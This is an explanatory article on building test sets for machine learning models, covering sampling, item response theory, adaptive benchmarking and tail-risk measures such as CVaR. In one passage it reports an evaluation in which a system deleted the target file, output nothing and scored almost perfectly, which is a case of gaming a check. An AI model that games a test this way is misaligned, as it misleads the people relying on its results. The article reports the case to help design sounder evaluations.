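# Building test sets that expose poor performance in machine learning models

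## What a test set is for and how its cases are chosen

A test set is a collection of inputs that engineers run through a machine learning model to find out how well it works. The model might label photographs, answer questions or drive a simulated car. There are nearly always more possible inputs than anyone can run and check, so engineers must select some of them, and the weaknesses they can find depend on which they select. Evaluators usually report the average result, which is a poor guide when a few bad results cause most of the harm. A model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong almost every time for one kind of request. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to select cases with the worst results in mind, borrowing from educational testing, software testing and finance. In finance, a common measure of risk is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss within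 the worst few per cent of outcomes.

### The parts of a test

A test case is one unit of a test, such as a question, an image, a starting state or an opponent. Educational testing calls it an "item". The pool is the full set of candidate cases. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) describes a pool that is too big to use in full. Training a controller for a racing game produces many policies, which are models that choose actions in an environment, and the developers must pick one to release. Players will confront it with hundreds or thousands of different opponents and conditions. Testing every policy against all of them is impractical, especially if human testers are needed.

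Their solution is to run a few reference models on the whole pool once, then use the results to select a short test for all later models. These results form a result matrix, with a row for each test case and a column for each reference model. The invented example below has five cases and three racing policies. Each entry is the percentage of 50 races that the policy finished without a collision.

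| Test case | Target weight | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dry track, no rival | 30% | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| 2. Dry track, cautious rival | 30% | 90 | 84 | 82 |
| 3. Dry track, aggressive rival | 20% | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| 4. Wet track, cautious rival | 10% | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 5. Wet track, aggressive rival | 10% | 20 | 50 | 76 |
| *Full test score* | | 82 | 81 | 85 |
| *Short test, cases 2 and 3* | | 85 | 80 | 83 |
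| *Short test, cases 4 and 5* | | 45 | 65 | 83 |

The target weights set how much each case counts in the full test. They are a judgement about what matters, and they can change. Morrill and colleagues point out that a game's designers may later decide to tolerate riskier driving, and cases that penalise leaving the track would then deserve less weight. A test score is the weighted average of a model's results. Both short tests here weight their two cases equally. The test score error is the absolute difference between a model's scores on the short and full tests. For model A, the test made of cases 2 and 3 has an error of 3 points.

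### Three purposes that pull apart

That short test estimates every model's full score to within 3 points. But it ranks A first when C is the best of the three, and it doesn't reveal that A crashes in four races out of five on a wet track with an aggressive rival. The test made of cases 4 and 5 ranks C first and reveals A's failure, but its estimate of A's overall score is off by 37 points. Estimating average performance, choosing between models and finding failures are different tasks, and a set of cases that works well for one can be useless for another.

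The most basic way to estimate an average is simple random sampling, in which every case in the pool has the same chance of selection and the estimate is the model's mean result on the selected cases. The standard error measures how far that mean typically strays from the true average. It equals the standard deviation of the individual results divided by √n, where n is the number of cases. For pass/fail results, this is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass rate. If a model passes 90% of the time, the standard error on 100 random cases is 3 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples give a pass rate within 6 points of the true one. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

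*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends printing the standard error beside every score, warns that the √n formula can understate that error when cases come in clusters, such as several questions on one passage of text. A standard error that allows for the clusters can be more than three times the naive one. The formula's validity also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly these questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The √n formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and choosing them adds no random variation.

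Stratified sampling gets more precision from the same number of cases. The evaluator divides the pool into strata, samples within each, and weights the results by each stratum's share of the pool. Suppose 80% of a large pool is easy, with a 98% pass rate, and 20% is hard, with a 50% pass rate. The true average is 88.4%, and a simple random sample of 100 estimates it with a standard error of 3.2 points. Taking exactly 80 easy and 20 hard cases reduces the standard error to 2.6 points. Neyman allocation makes the number of cases from each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its results. In this example, that means about 53 easy and 47 hard cases, which reduces the standard error to 2.1 points. A simple random sample would need about 228 cases to match that.

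Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance. *ReLE* (2026), a system for evaluating Chinese language models, handles this by first running each model on 5% of every stratum, then concentrating the remaining testing where results varied most. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, formed strata from predictions of how well the model would do on each case. On image datasets, this improved efficiency up to tenfold over simple random sampling. The usual comparison is still a random baseline, a test of the same size drawn at random from the pool, which is surprisingly hard to beat.

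Choosing between two models requires knowing only how their performance differs, and cases that both pass or both fail don't affect that difference. If two models disagree on 4% of the pool, a random sample of 100 contains about four cases that help with the choice. Which cases help depends on the models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that a hard question can be informative about a strong model but too hard for a weak one, so no fixed selection is best for all models.

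Small random samples do worst at finding failures. If a failure affects 1 case in 1,000, the chance that 100 random cases contain no instance of it is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires roughly 3,000 cases. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that two language models failed on 0.0254% and 0.0614% of inputs from one family of school arithmetic problems, taking the majority answer of 16 attempts. The second model fails 2.4 times as often as the first, but a random test of 100 problems would give both a perfect score about nine times in ten.

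An evaluator who wants failures can instead select cases the model is likely to get wrong, but this makes its accuracy harder to estimate. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight ways of selecting 200 images from large unlabelled collections. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random samples exposed 14.6 misclassifications on average, while DeepEST, a method that favours images the classifier seems unsure about, exposed 80.5. The raw error rate in the DeepEST samples would imply an accuracy of about 60%, although all three classifiers tested were above 90%. DeepEST corrects for this by giving less weight to cases it was more likely to pick. This removes the bias, but the estimates still vary widely and were among the worst in the comparison. DeepEST's advantage over random sampling also depends on failures being rare. On CIFAR100, a harder image set where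 the classifiers were wrong about 39% of the time, it found 136.4 errors against 78.0 for random sampling.

One sample can sometimes both expose many failures and estimate accuracy well. *DeepSample* also includes a simpler scheme that picks each image with probability proportional to the classifier's uncertainty about it. This found 69.8 errors on MNIST and still estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling did. In the stratified example above, the sample with 47 hard cases would contain about 25 failures, against 12 in a simple random sample, and it estimates the average better. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated such comparisons with 17 language models fine-tuned to classify computer code. It describes the two aims as "complementary but often conflicting", but the statistical sampling methods it tested showed no systematic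 trade-off between them. Each method's performance varied a good deal with the task and the model. These results suggest that one sample can serve both aims when the evaluator can predict reasonably well where the model will fail and reweights the results properly.

### The worst 5% of what?

A tail is the bad end of a range of outcomes. The tail fraction, η, is the share of outcomes in the tail, such as the worst 5%. A tail fraction means little unless it is clear what the outcomes are, since in work on testing they may be test cases, groups of inputs, runs or models.

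One of Kim and colleagues' problem templates asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82% of one model's failures on this template occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7, and other values rarely caused trouble. The hardest few per cent of cases account for most of the failures, so a test made only of those cases would look very different from the average.

When the tail is defined by group, the concern is which groups the model serves poorly. If a speech recogniser correctly transcribes 98% of recordings for nine-tenths of its speakers and 68% for the remaining tenth, who share an accent, its average is 95%. The tail here is every recording from the speakers with that accent, including those transcribed correctly, so no single recording has to be unusually hard.

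A model can respond differently each time it runs on the same case, so some failures appear in only a small share of runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that language models given identical prompts many times produced unsafe or otherwise failed responses about 5.5% of the time, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. A prompt with a 5.5% failure rate passes a single trial 94.5% of the time, but a million such requests would produce about 55,000 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by number of requests, and notes that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures after release.

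An average score also hides whether results vary between cases or between repeated runs of the same case. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, and results varied more from question to question. On judging whether arguments are logically valid, repeated attempts at the same question disagreed more. Adding questions would help locate weak spots in the first task, while adding attempts per question would be more useful for the second.

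The tail over models differs from the others because the bad outcome is an error in the test result. In the racing table, the short test made of cases 4 and 5 is off by 37 points for A and only 2 for C, so A is its worst-case model. Morrill and colleagues worry about this kind of error because developers may have both aggressive and polite racing policies when they build a short test, without knowing which kind they will want to assess later. The test has to be accurate for either. A test can succeed in this sense without containing any hard cases. The one made of cases 2 and 3 is never off by more than 3 points, even though it leaves out the wet track.

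### What designers are advised to cover

Recent guidance starts from the decision that the results will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity, where the worrying outcome is that the model succeeds. Its running example is an official deciding whether to allow the release of a system that might help insiders attack critical infrastructure. The paper works from that decision to the threats that matter, then to the capabilities those threats depend on, and finally to a threshold, such as producing code that spreads through a network and does damage in 10% of attempts. The threshold determines how hard the cases should be, with some at that level and some a little below it so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching it.

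A test suite should cover whatever might affect performance, such as the type of vulnerability or the programming language, because models improve unevenly. It should also include more than one case for each skill, since a capable model can fail a case for an incidental reason and a weak one can pass by luck. Designers with limited money have to balance the number of cases against their quality, because neither one excellent case nor many poor ones is informative. They should also estimate how long the suite will stay useful before models outgrow it.

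Gekker and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong. Evaluators have used problems from a hacking competition to measure cyber capability, though some of those problems test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze. In another test, a system that had to output the same content as a certain file deleted the file, output nothing, and scored almost perfectly. Their advice comes from practitioners' experience, and they say it still needs experimental validation.

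Most evaluators pick from existing tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that they read the cases where possible and check that the difficulty suits the models being tested. It also recommends checking whether models may have seen the answers in training and doing a power analysis, which calculates whether the test has enough cases to detect a difference of the size that matters.

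In practice, many benchmarks choose their cases more loosely than this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. In 12.3% of them, the cases came solely from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% relied partly on such convenience sampling. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Convenience sampling can limit what a benchmark measures. For example, a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from its questions will not predict how well models handle larger numbers. The paper recommends random or stratified sampling, together with cases that probe known weaknesses, such as the same question in several phrasings. Adding cases that probe weaknesses shifts the average, so a designer who follows both recommendations has to set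 the target weights carefully or report the two sets of results separately.

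## Test assembly in educational testing and its use for language models

Examination boards have selected short tests from large pools of questions for decades. They write questions all year round, try them out on students, and store them in an item bank with statistics on how hard each one proved. *Linear Models for Optimal Test Design* (van der Linden, 2005) explains that item banks became attractive for university admissions because developing a new test every year was expensive. Individualised teaching then made them necessary, since students at different stages needed different tests. But percentage scores aren't comparable when people answer different questions, so examiners needed a way to put everyone on one scale.

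### Ability, difficulty and information

Item response theory does this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In its two-parameter logistic model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with ability near b. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so examiners often give the reference group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a question has a = 1, someone two units above its difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and someone two units below has a 12% chance. With a = 2, the chances are 98% and 2%.

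Examiners first collect answers from many people and estimate the abilities and question parameters that best fit those answers. They then hold the question parameters fixed and estimate a new test-taker's ability from whichever questions that person answered. The calculation assumes that, among people of equal ability, success on one question is unrelated to success on another.

Some questions narrow down the ability estimate more than others. A question's information at ability θ is a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, a question exactly at the test-taker's level provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that is two units too easy or too hard provides only 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, because the examiner could mostly predict the result. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five questions at the right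 level give a total of 6.25 and a standard error of 0.4. It would take 60 questions that are two units off to reach the same standard error.

High discrimination helps only when a test-taker's ability is close to the question's difficulty. A question with discrimination a = 2 provides 1.0 unit of information at its own difficulty, four times as much as one with a = 1, but only 0.07 two units away. An examiner therefore has to decide whom the test should measure well before choosing the best questions.

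### Test assembly as an optimisation problem

van der Linden complains that testing organisations mostly used this theory to weed out bad questions after the event. He wanted them to engineer tests to a specification, as other industries do with their products, using linear programming.

Each question i in the bank gets a variable xᵢ, which equals 1 if the question goes into the test and 0 if not. Most requirements can then be written as limits on sums of these variables. A test of n questions requires Σxᵢ = n. If the test must contain 14 vocabulary questions, the variables for all vocabulary questions in the bank must add up to 14. If one question gives away the answer to another, their two variables may add up to at most 1.

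The examiner also needs something to maximise. van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga (1989) proposed a "maximin" objective. The examiner picks a few ability levels θₖ and gives each a weight rₖ, for instance by distributing 100 chips along the ability scale. The computer then solves

maximise z, subject to Σ Iᵢ(θₖ)xᵢ ≥ rₖz at every level k

where Iᵢ(θₖ) is the information that question i provides at level θₖ. With equal weights, z is the lowest total information at any of the levels, and maximising it raises that floor. The objective protects the test-takers whom a short test would otherwise measure worst. In the terms used for machine learning, the tail here is over models, and nothing in the objective favours hard cases.

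A maximin test can be far from a hard one. *Achievement test construction using 0-1 linear programming* (Adema, Boekkooi-Timminga and van der Linden, 1991) gives an example in which 40 questions are chosen from a simulated bank of 600 English questions, all with a = 1. The test had to contain 14 vocabulary, 16 grammar and 10 reading questions, of which 16 were multiple choice and 24 were essays. It also had to take at most 1,500 seconds and measure equally well at abilities −1, 0 and 1. There are more than 10^62 ways to pick 40 questions from 600, so the program first allowed fractional values of xᵢ. Solving this easier problem gave an upper limit of 7.861 for z. The program then searched for a whole-number solution close to that limit and found one with z = 7.859, in under half a minute on a computer of the time.

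The resulting test provides 7.859 units of information at abilities −1 and 1, and 9.982 at ability 0. Forty questions with difficulty exactly 0 would provide 10 at ability 0, so nearly all the selected questions must have difficulties near 0. Such questions increase the minimum information, which occurs one unit either side of the average ability, more than a mixture of easy and hard questions would.

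### The greedy alternative

A greedy procedure adds one question at a time, choosing the one that most improves the test so far. It is quick and easy to program, but it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose an examiner has three questions with a = 1, wants a test of two, and gives equal weight to abilities −2 and 2.

| Question or test | Information at ability −2 | Information at ability 2 | Lower of the two |
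|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question (b = −2) | 0.250 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Middling question (b = 0) | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Hard question (b = 2) | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| *Greedy test: middling and easy* | 0.355 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| *Best test: easy and hard* | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.268 |

The greedy procedure takes the middling question first because it has the highest floor on its own. After that, no second question can raise the floor above 0.123, less than half of what the best pair achieves. Morrill and colleagues similarly warn that selecting cases for their racing tests in stages saves computation but may make the tests less accurate than choosing all the cases together.

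Requirements on content can cause the same trouble, since early picks may use up places needed for later ones. *Adaptive item selection under matroid constraints* (Bengs, Brefeld and Kroehne, 2018) shows that when the aim is to maximise information at one ability level, a greedy procedure is still optimal under some simple requirements, such as limits on the number of questions from each topic. The guarantee generally fails once requirements overlap, for example when a test has quotas for both topic and format.

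Overlapping requirements are normal in practice. Swanson and Stocking (1993), in *A Model and Heuristic For Solving Very Large Item Selection Problems*, say that real item banks contain 300 to 5,000 questions and specifications contain 50 to 300 constraints. With so many constraints, there may be no test that satisfies them all, in which case an exact solver returns no test. They recommend treating the constraints as weighted goals and minimising the total shortfall, because test specialists usually want to come as close as possible to meeting all the requirements and will revise the result by hand anyway.

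Greedy selection can still work much better than choosing each case individually. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried both on 1,000 adversarial dialogues used to test the safety of language models. They measured how well a subset reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models not used in the selection, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The 51 cases that were most informative individually scored 0.68, below the random baseline of 0.78. A greedy procedure that at each step added the case that most reduced the models' combined standard errors scored 0.87. This is probably because the most informative cases tend to be informative about the same models, and only the greedy procedure takes account of what the test already covers.

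### Fluid Benchmarking

Computerised adaptive testing selects questions for each test-taker instead of using one test for everybody. The computer starts with a rough guess at the test-taker's ability and asks the question that provides the most information at that level. It updates the estimate after each answer before picking the next question, so a right answer usually leads to a harder one. Testing ends after a fixed number of questions or once the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

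Hofmann and colleagues applied this to language models in a method called Fluid Benchmarking. They took the published results of 102 models on six benchmarks, including tests of school science, arithmetic and common sense, and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark. They then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 saved points each during pretraining, the first phase of training on text, using 10 to 500 questions per benchmark.

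"Fluid Language Model Benchmarking" compared its method, Fluid Benchmarking, with two baselines that drew questions at random. One baseline reported plain accuracy, and the other converted the answers into an ability estimate. The comparison used two measures, rank distance and variation, and lower is better for both. Rank distance is how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark meant to test the same capability. Variation is how much scores fluctuated between successive versions of a model, relative to the model's overall progress.

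| Questions per benchmark | Measure | Random, accuracy | Random, ability estimate | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | Variation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | Variation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 500 | Variation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in ranking comes from the ability estimate, which anyone can calculate from a random sample once the question parameters are available. With 500 questions, adaptive selection adds almost nothing to that improvement, but it still roughly halves the variation.

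Fluid Benchmarking also beat five published methods on these measures, though sometimes narrowly. Its rank distance was 8.7, compared with 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks, which uses a fixed set of about 100 questions chosen with item response theory. The difference in variation was larger, and tinyBenchmarks' score of 30.5 was worse than that of random questions scored by accuracy. Metabench, which is also a fixed selection based on item response theory, almost matched Fluid Benchmarking on rank distance but had three times the variation. Anchor Points, which clusters similar questions and picks representatives, had a rank distance of 15.2 with 50 questions, compared with 8.8 for Fluid Benchmarking. The other two methods deliberately keep difficult questions. One of them, MAGI, had a rank distance of 14.5 with 1,848 questions, compared with 8.3 for Fluid Benchmarking with the same number.

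These are good results for tracking training and ranking models, but an adaptive test is a poor way to find failures. It selects questions that the model has about an even chance of getting right. When a model's ability is four units above the difficulty of a question with discrimination a = 1, the model has a 1.8% chance of failing, and the question provides so little information that the test will hardly ever include it. The model would fail about 180 of 10,000 such questions, and the adaptive test would miss nearly all of those failures. The selected questions are also unrepresentative, so the share answered correctly does not indicate overall accuracy, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out in a study of adaptive testing for an evolving AI agent. The evaluator has to report the ability estimate or convert it into a predicted score.

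Selecting for high discrimination can also exclude questions that expose weaknesses in strong models. Hofmann and colleagues found that a 100-question adaptive test on one benchmark contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for a random one. Strong models are often marked wrong on mislabelled questions, so these questions have low discrimination and the procedure avoids them. But a valid question that some strong models get wrong would also have low discrimination, so someone looking for weaknesses should read the low-discrimination questions before discarding them.

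### Too few test-takers

Educational testers usually estimate question parameters from large samples of people, whereas language model evaluators have thousands of questions but few models. If 30 test-takers all had an ability equal to a question's difficulty, and the evaluator knew those abilities, the estimated difficulty would have a standard error of 0.37 with a = 1. That is more than a third of the standard deviation of ability on the usual scale. With 1,000 test-takers, the standard error would be 0.06. Real conditions are less favourable because abilities are unknown and most differ from the question's difficulty.

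Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined this mismatch between AI benchmark data and the conditions the standard methods were built for in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which studies AI coding agents, cites their finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover question parameters well. It also follows their advice to simulate answers from the fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers that model's parameters.

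*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimated difficulties from 12 language models of very different sizes, left out each model in turn, and concluded that 12 were enough for stable estimates. This check can show that no single model dominates the results, but not that the difficulties are accurate or would hold for a model unlike the 12, so the warning about small samples still applies.

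Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that running the same model repeatedly reduces noise in its answers but doesn't add an independent test-taker, and that related models aren't fully independent either. Hofmann and colleagues left fine-tuned and merged models out of their set of 102 because clusters of near-copies could distort the question parameters. Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the correct answer, when available. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the question parameters more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. However, many commercial models don't expose these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering may have no simple probability to report.

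For agents, it is not obvious what counts as a test-taker. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. The Stanford AIMS Lab treats each combination as a separate test-taker, because an "ability" estimated from its results depends partly on the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a reanalysis of a software-repair benchmark in which the same model's score varied by up to 30 percentage points between scaffolds.

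Errors in the parameters are especially harmful when a computer optimises the test. The computer selects questions with the highest estimated information, which will include some whose discrimination was overestimated by chance in the small sample. The finished test is then less precise than calculated. Veldkamp, Matteucci and de Jong (2012) studied robust test assembly, which allows for this uncertainty when selecting questions.

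### Questions that change

Adaptive testing also relies on each question keeping the same difficulty and discrimination from one group of test-takers to the next. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that the parameters they estimated describe the questions only in relation to the models they tested. For example, if a question leaks into training data, newer models may answer it easily, while its recorded difficulty still reflects the older models' performance.

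Improvements in models cause problems even if no questions leak. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions none of the original models answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches those questions, and the procedure cannot rank them by difficulty. They recommend updating the parameters regularly, which requires running recent models on the whole pool and so uses some of the computation that the procedure saves.

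Spagliardi and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should always check adaptive selection against random sampling. On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 safety prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts reached a ranking agreement of 0.91, against 0.73 for six random ones. On SafetyBench, random samples needed about 556 questions to reach 0.90, while adaptive tests reached only 0.82 with 3,000. The SafetyBench parameters came from just 19 models, which may partly explain this result. It can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive selection did slightly better than random sampling on a biology benchmark with equally few models.

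### More than one ability

The two-parameter model gives each test-taker a single number for ability, which describes language models surprisingly well on average. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the abilities estimated from different pretraining benchmarks mostly rose and fell together. Hofmann and colleagues tried estimating two to five abilities per benchmark instead of one, but this did not consistently improve the fit.

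The exceptions tend to be the models an evaluator most wants to know about. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability across all six benchmarks, a model called Amber appeared to improve throughout training, even though its accuracy on a truthfulness test was falling. The combined fit gave most weight to the truthfulness questions that followed the general trend. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that a model specialised in mathematics was the hardest to predict, and that allowing several abilities greatly reduced the error for it. For phi-4, however, the single-ability version remained much more accurate. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a high average correlation between questions can hide several distinct abilities, and can lead evaluators to select redundant questions and test too narrow a skill.

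If discrimination is positive, the model assumes that a test-taker with higher ability has a better chance on every question. Games can violate this assumption. If opponents are treated as the questions, a stronger player should do better against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock does better against scissors than one who always chooses paper, so rock must have more ability than paper. Against rock, paper does better than scissors, so paper must have more ability than scissors. But against paper, scissors does better than rock, so scissors must have more ability than rock. No set of abilities can satisfy all three comparisons, and such results are called intransitive.

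The earlier racing example shows a milder version of this. Model A did better than C on a dry track with no rival, but far worse on a wet track with an aggressive rival. The two-parameter model will be wrong about one of those cases, whichever of A and C it gives the higher ability.

For test selection, this means that a policy that beats a strong opponent may still lose to a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, each player scores 50% against all three opponents, counting a draw as half a win. A test against rock alone would score paper at 100% and scissors at 0%. Adding paper as a second opponent still leaves errors of 25 percentage points for two of the three players, and only the full set gives every player the right score. Morrill and colleagues cite educational testing as a precedent for their work, but say that intransitive relationships between policies make it necessary to include diverse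 test cases. Their method compares possible short tests directly on the reference models' results, without estimating abilities or difficulties.

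## Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and other tail measures

Judging models by their worst cases, or short tests by their worst errors, requires a rule that turns a list of results into one number. Such rules usually work on losses, which are numbers that get larger as results get worse, such as a failure rate, the size of a mistake in a calculation, or the error in a test score.

Suppose a model has these losses on ten equally weighted test cases: 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. Its mean loss is 0.25. A second model that loses 0.25 on every case has the same mean, but only the first model performs very badly on any case.

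The simplest tail measure is the maximum loss, which is 1.0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. It depends on a single case, so one mislabelled question can determine it, and adding cases to the test can raise it but never lower it. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction η of cases, defined as the smallest number t such that at least a share 1 − η of the losses are no greater than t. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss within that worst fraction.

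With η = 20%, the first model's tail contains two cases, and its CVaR is (0.6 + 1.0)/2 = 0.8. With η = 15%, the tail contains one and a half cases, so the second-worst case gets half weight and the CVaR is (1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5, or about 0.87. The second model has a CVaR of 0.25 for every η.

| Tail fraction η | VaR of the first model | CVaR of the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.46 |
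| 20% | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.00 |

When η = 100%, CVaR is the mean loss. As η shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the maximum loss (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019, *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*). An evaluator can therefore use η to set how much rare bad results count.

VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't depend on how large the losses within it are. If the worst loss were 10 instead of 1.0, the VaR at η = 15% would still be 0.6, while the CVaR would rise from 0.87 to 6.87. VaR can also jump when η changes only slightly. Reducing η from 21% to 19% doubles the first model's VaR, from 0.3 to 0.6, but raises its CVaR only from 0.78 to 0.81.

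Papers use different conventions for these measures, so it helps to check which one a paper follows. Finance often labels them by the share of outcomes outside the tail, so "CVaR at the 95% level" usually means the average of the worst 5%. Many machine learning papers label the same quantity 5%. Confusing the two conventions can change the result substantially. The first model's worst 5% averages 1.0, while its worst 95% averages 0.26. Reinforcement learning papers often measure returns, where higher is better, so the tail is at the low end and a higher CVaR is better.

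### Two ways to calculate it

Sorting the losses and averaging the worst ones is easy for one finished test. It is awkward for a designer who is still adjusting the model or the test, because every adjustment can change which outcomes are in the tail. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which takes its name from the two mathematicians who published it in 2000, avoids the sorting:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / η }

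Here L is the loss, E is the average over all outcomes, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. For the ten losses with η = 15%, two exceed t = 0.3, by 0.3 and 0.7. The average excess over all ten cases is 0.1, so the expression equals 0.3 + 0.1/0.15 = 0.97. At t = 0.6 it equals 0.6 + 0.04/0.15 = 0.87, and at t = 1.0 it equals 1.0. The minimum is 0.87, the same answer as before.

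The sum is smallest when t is the VaR. Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount multiplied by the share of outcomes above t and divided by η. Raising t therefore lowers the sum as long as the share of outcomes above t is greater than η.

This lets a designer search for t and other choices at the same time. When the losses are simple enough functions of those choices, the search is a linear programming problem, like van der Linden's test assembly. For example, a designer could find the weights on a fixed set of test cases that give the lowest CVaR of test score error across the reference models. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) says that these techniques make many otherwise infeasible large calculations practical.

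Their 2002 paper also covers loss distributions with jumps, which include any finite list of test results. A common shortcut computes CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR, which is correct for smooth distributions but can be wrong for those with jumps. For the ten losses, it gives 0.80 at η = 15%, where the true worst-15% average is 0.87, and 0.63 at η = 20%, where the true average is 0.80. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the correct value in both cases.

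CVaR also has a "dual" definition as the highest average loss an adversary can produce by redistributing the weights of the outcomes, without making any outcome more than 1/η times as heavy as it was. Each of the ten losses starts with a weight of 10%, so with η = 20% no weight can exceed 50%. The adversary puts half the weight on the loss of 1.0 and half on the loss of 0.6, which gives 0.8 again.

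Curi and colleagues interpret this as protection against one kind of distribution shift. If no request becomes more than 20 times as common after release, and the model's behaviour on each request stays the same, its average loss cannot exceed its CVaR at η = 5%. This guarantee applies only to reweightings of outcomes that already occur, so it doesn't cover a kind of request that was missing from the pool. It is also pessimistic, because real shifts are seldom concentrated on exactly the requests that a model gets wrong. Estimators for the worst subpopulation reduce this pessimism by allowing reweighting only of groups that share chosen characteristics.

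### Coherence

Risk theorists call a measure coherent if it meets four conditions. If one model's loss is never higher than another's, its risk must not be higher either. Adding a fixed amount to every loss must raise the risk by that amount, and doubling every loss must double the risk. Finally, the risk of two losses combined must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a condition called subadditivity. CVaR meets all four conditions, while VaR meets the first three but can violate subadditivity.

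This can mislead a team that tests a system in parts. Suppose an assistant has a search component and a calculation component. Each fails on 4% of requests, independently of the other, and each failure adds a loss of 1. With η = 5%, each component has a VaR of 0, because 96% of its losses are 0. But at least one component fails on 7.84% of requests, so the assistant has a VaR of 1. A team using VaR could find no tail risk in either component and still release a system that has some. With CVaR, the team would see the risk when testing the components separately, because each has a CVaR of 0.8. The assistant's CVaR is 1.03, which is less than the components' sum of 1.6.

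The shortcut definition, which averages all losses at or above the VaR, fails here too, giving 0.04 for each component and 1.02 for the assistant. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warned that careless definitions of expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, can lose coherence when the loss distribution has jumps. Distributions of test results nearly always have them, so software that calculates CVaR should split the case at the boundary of the tail, as in the 15% example.

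*Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) treats all these measures as one family of weighted averages over outcomes sorted from worst to best. The mean gives every position the same weight, and the maximum loss gives all the weight to the worst position. CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the worst fraction η of outcomes. VaR puts all the weight on a single position and none on the worse ones.

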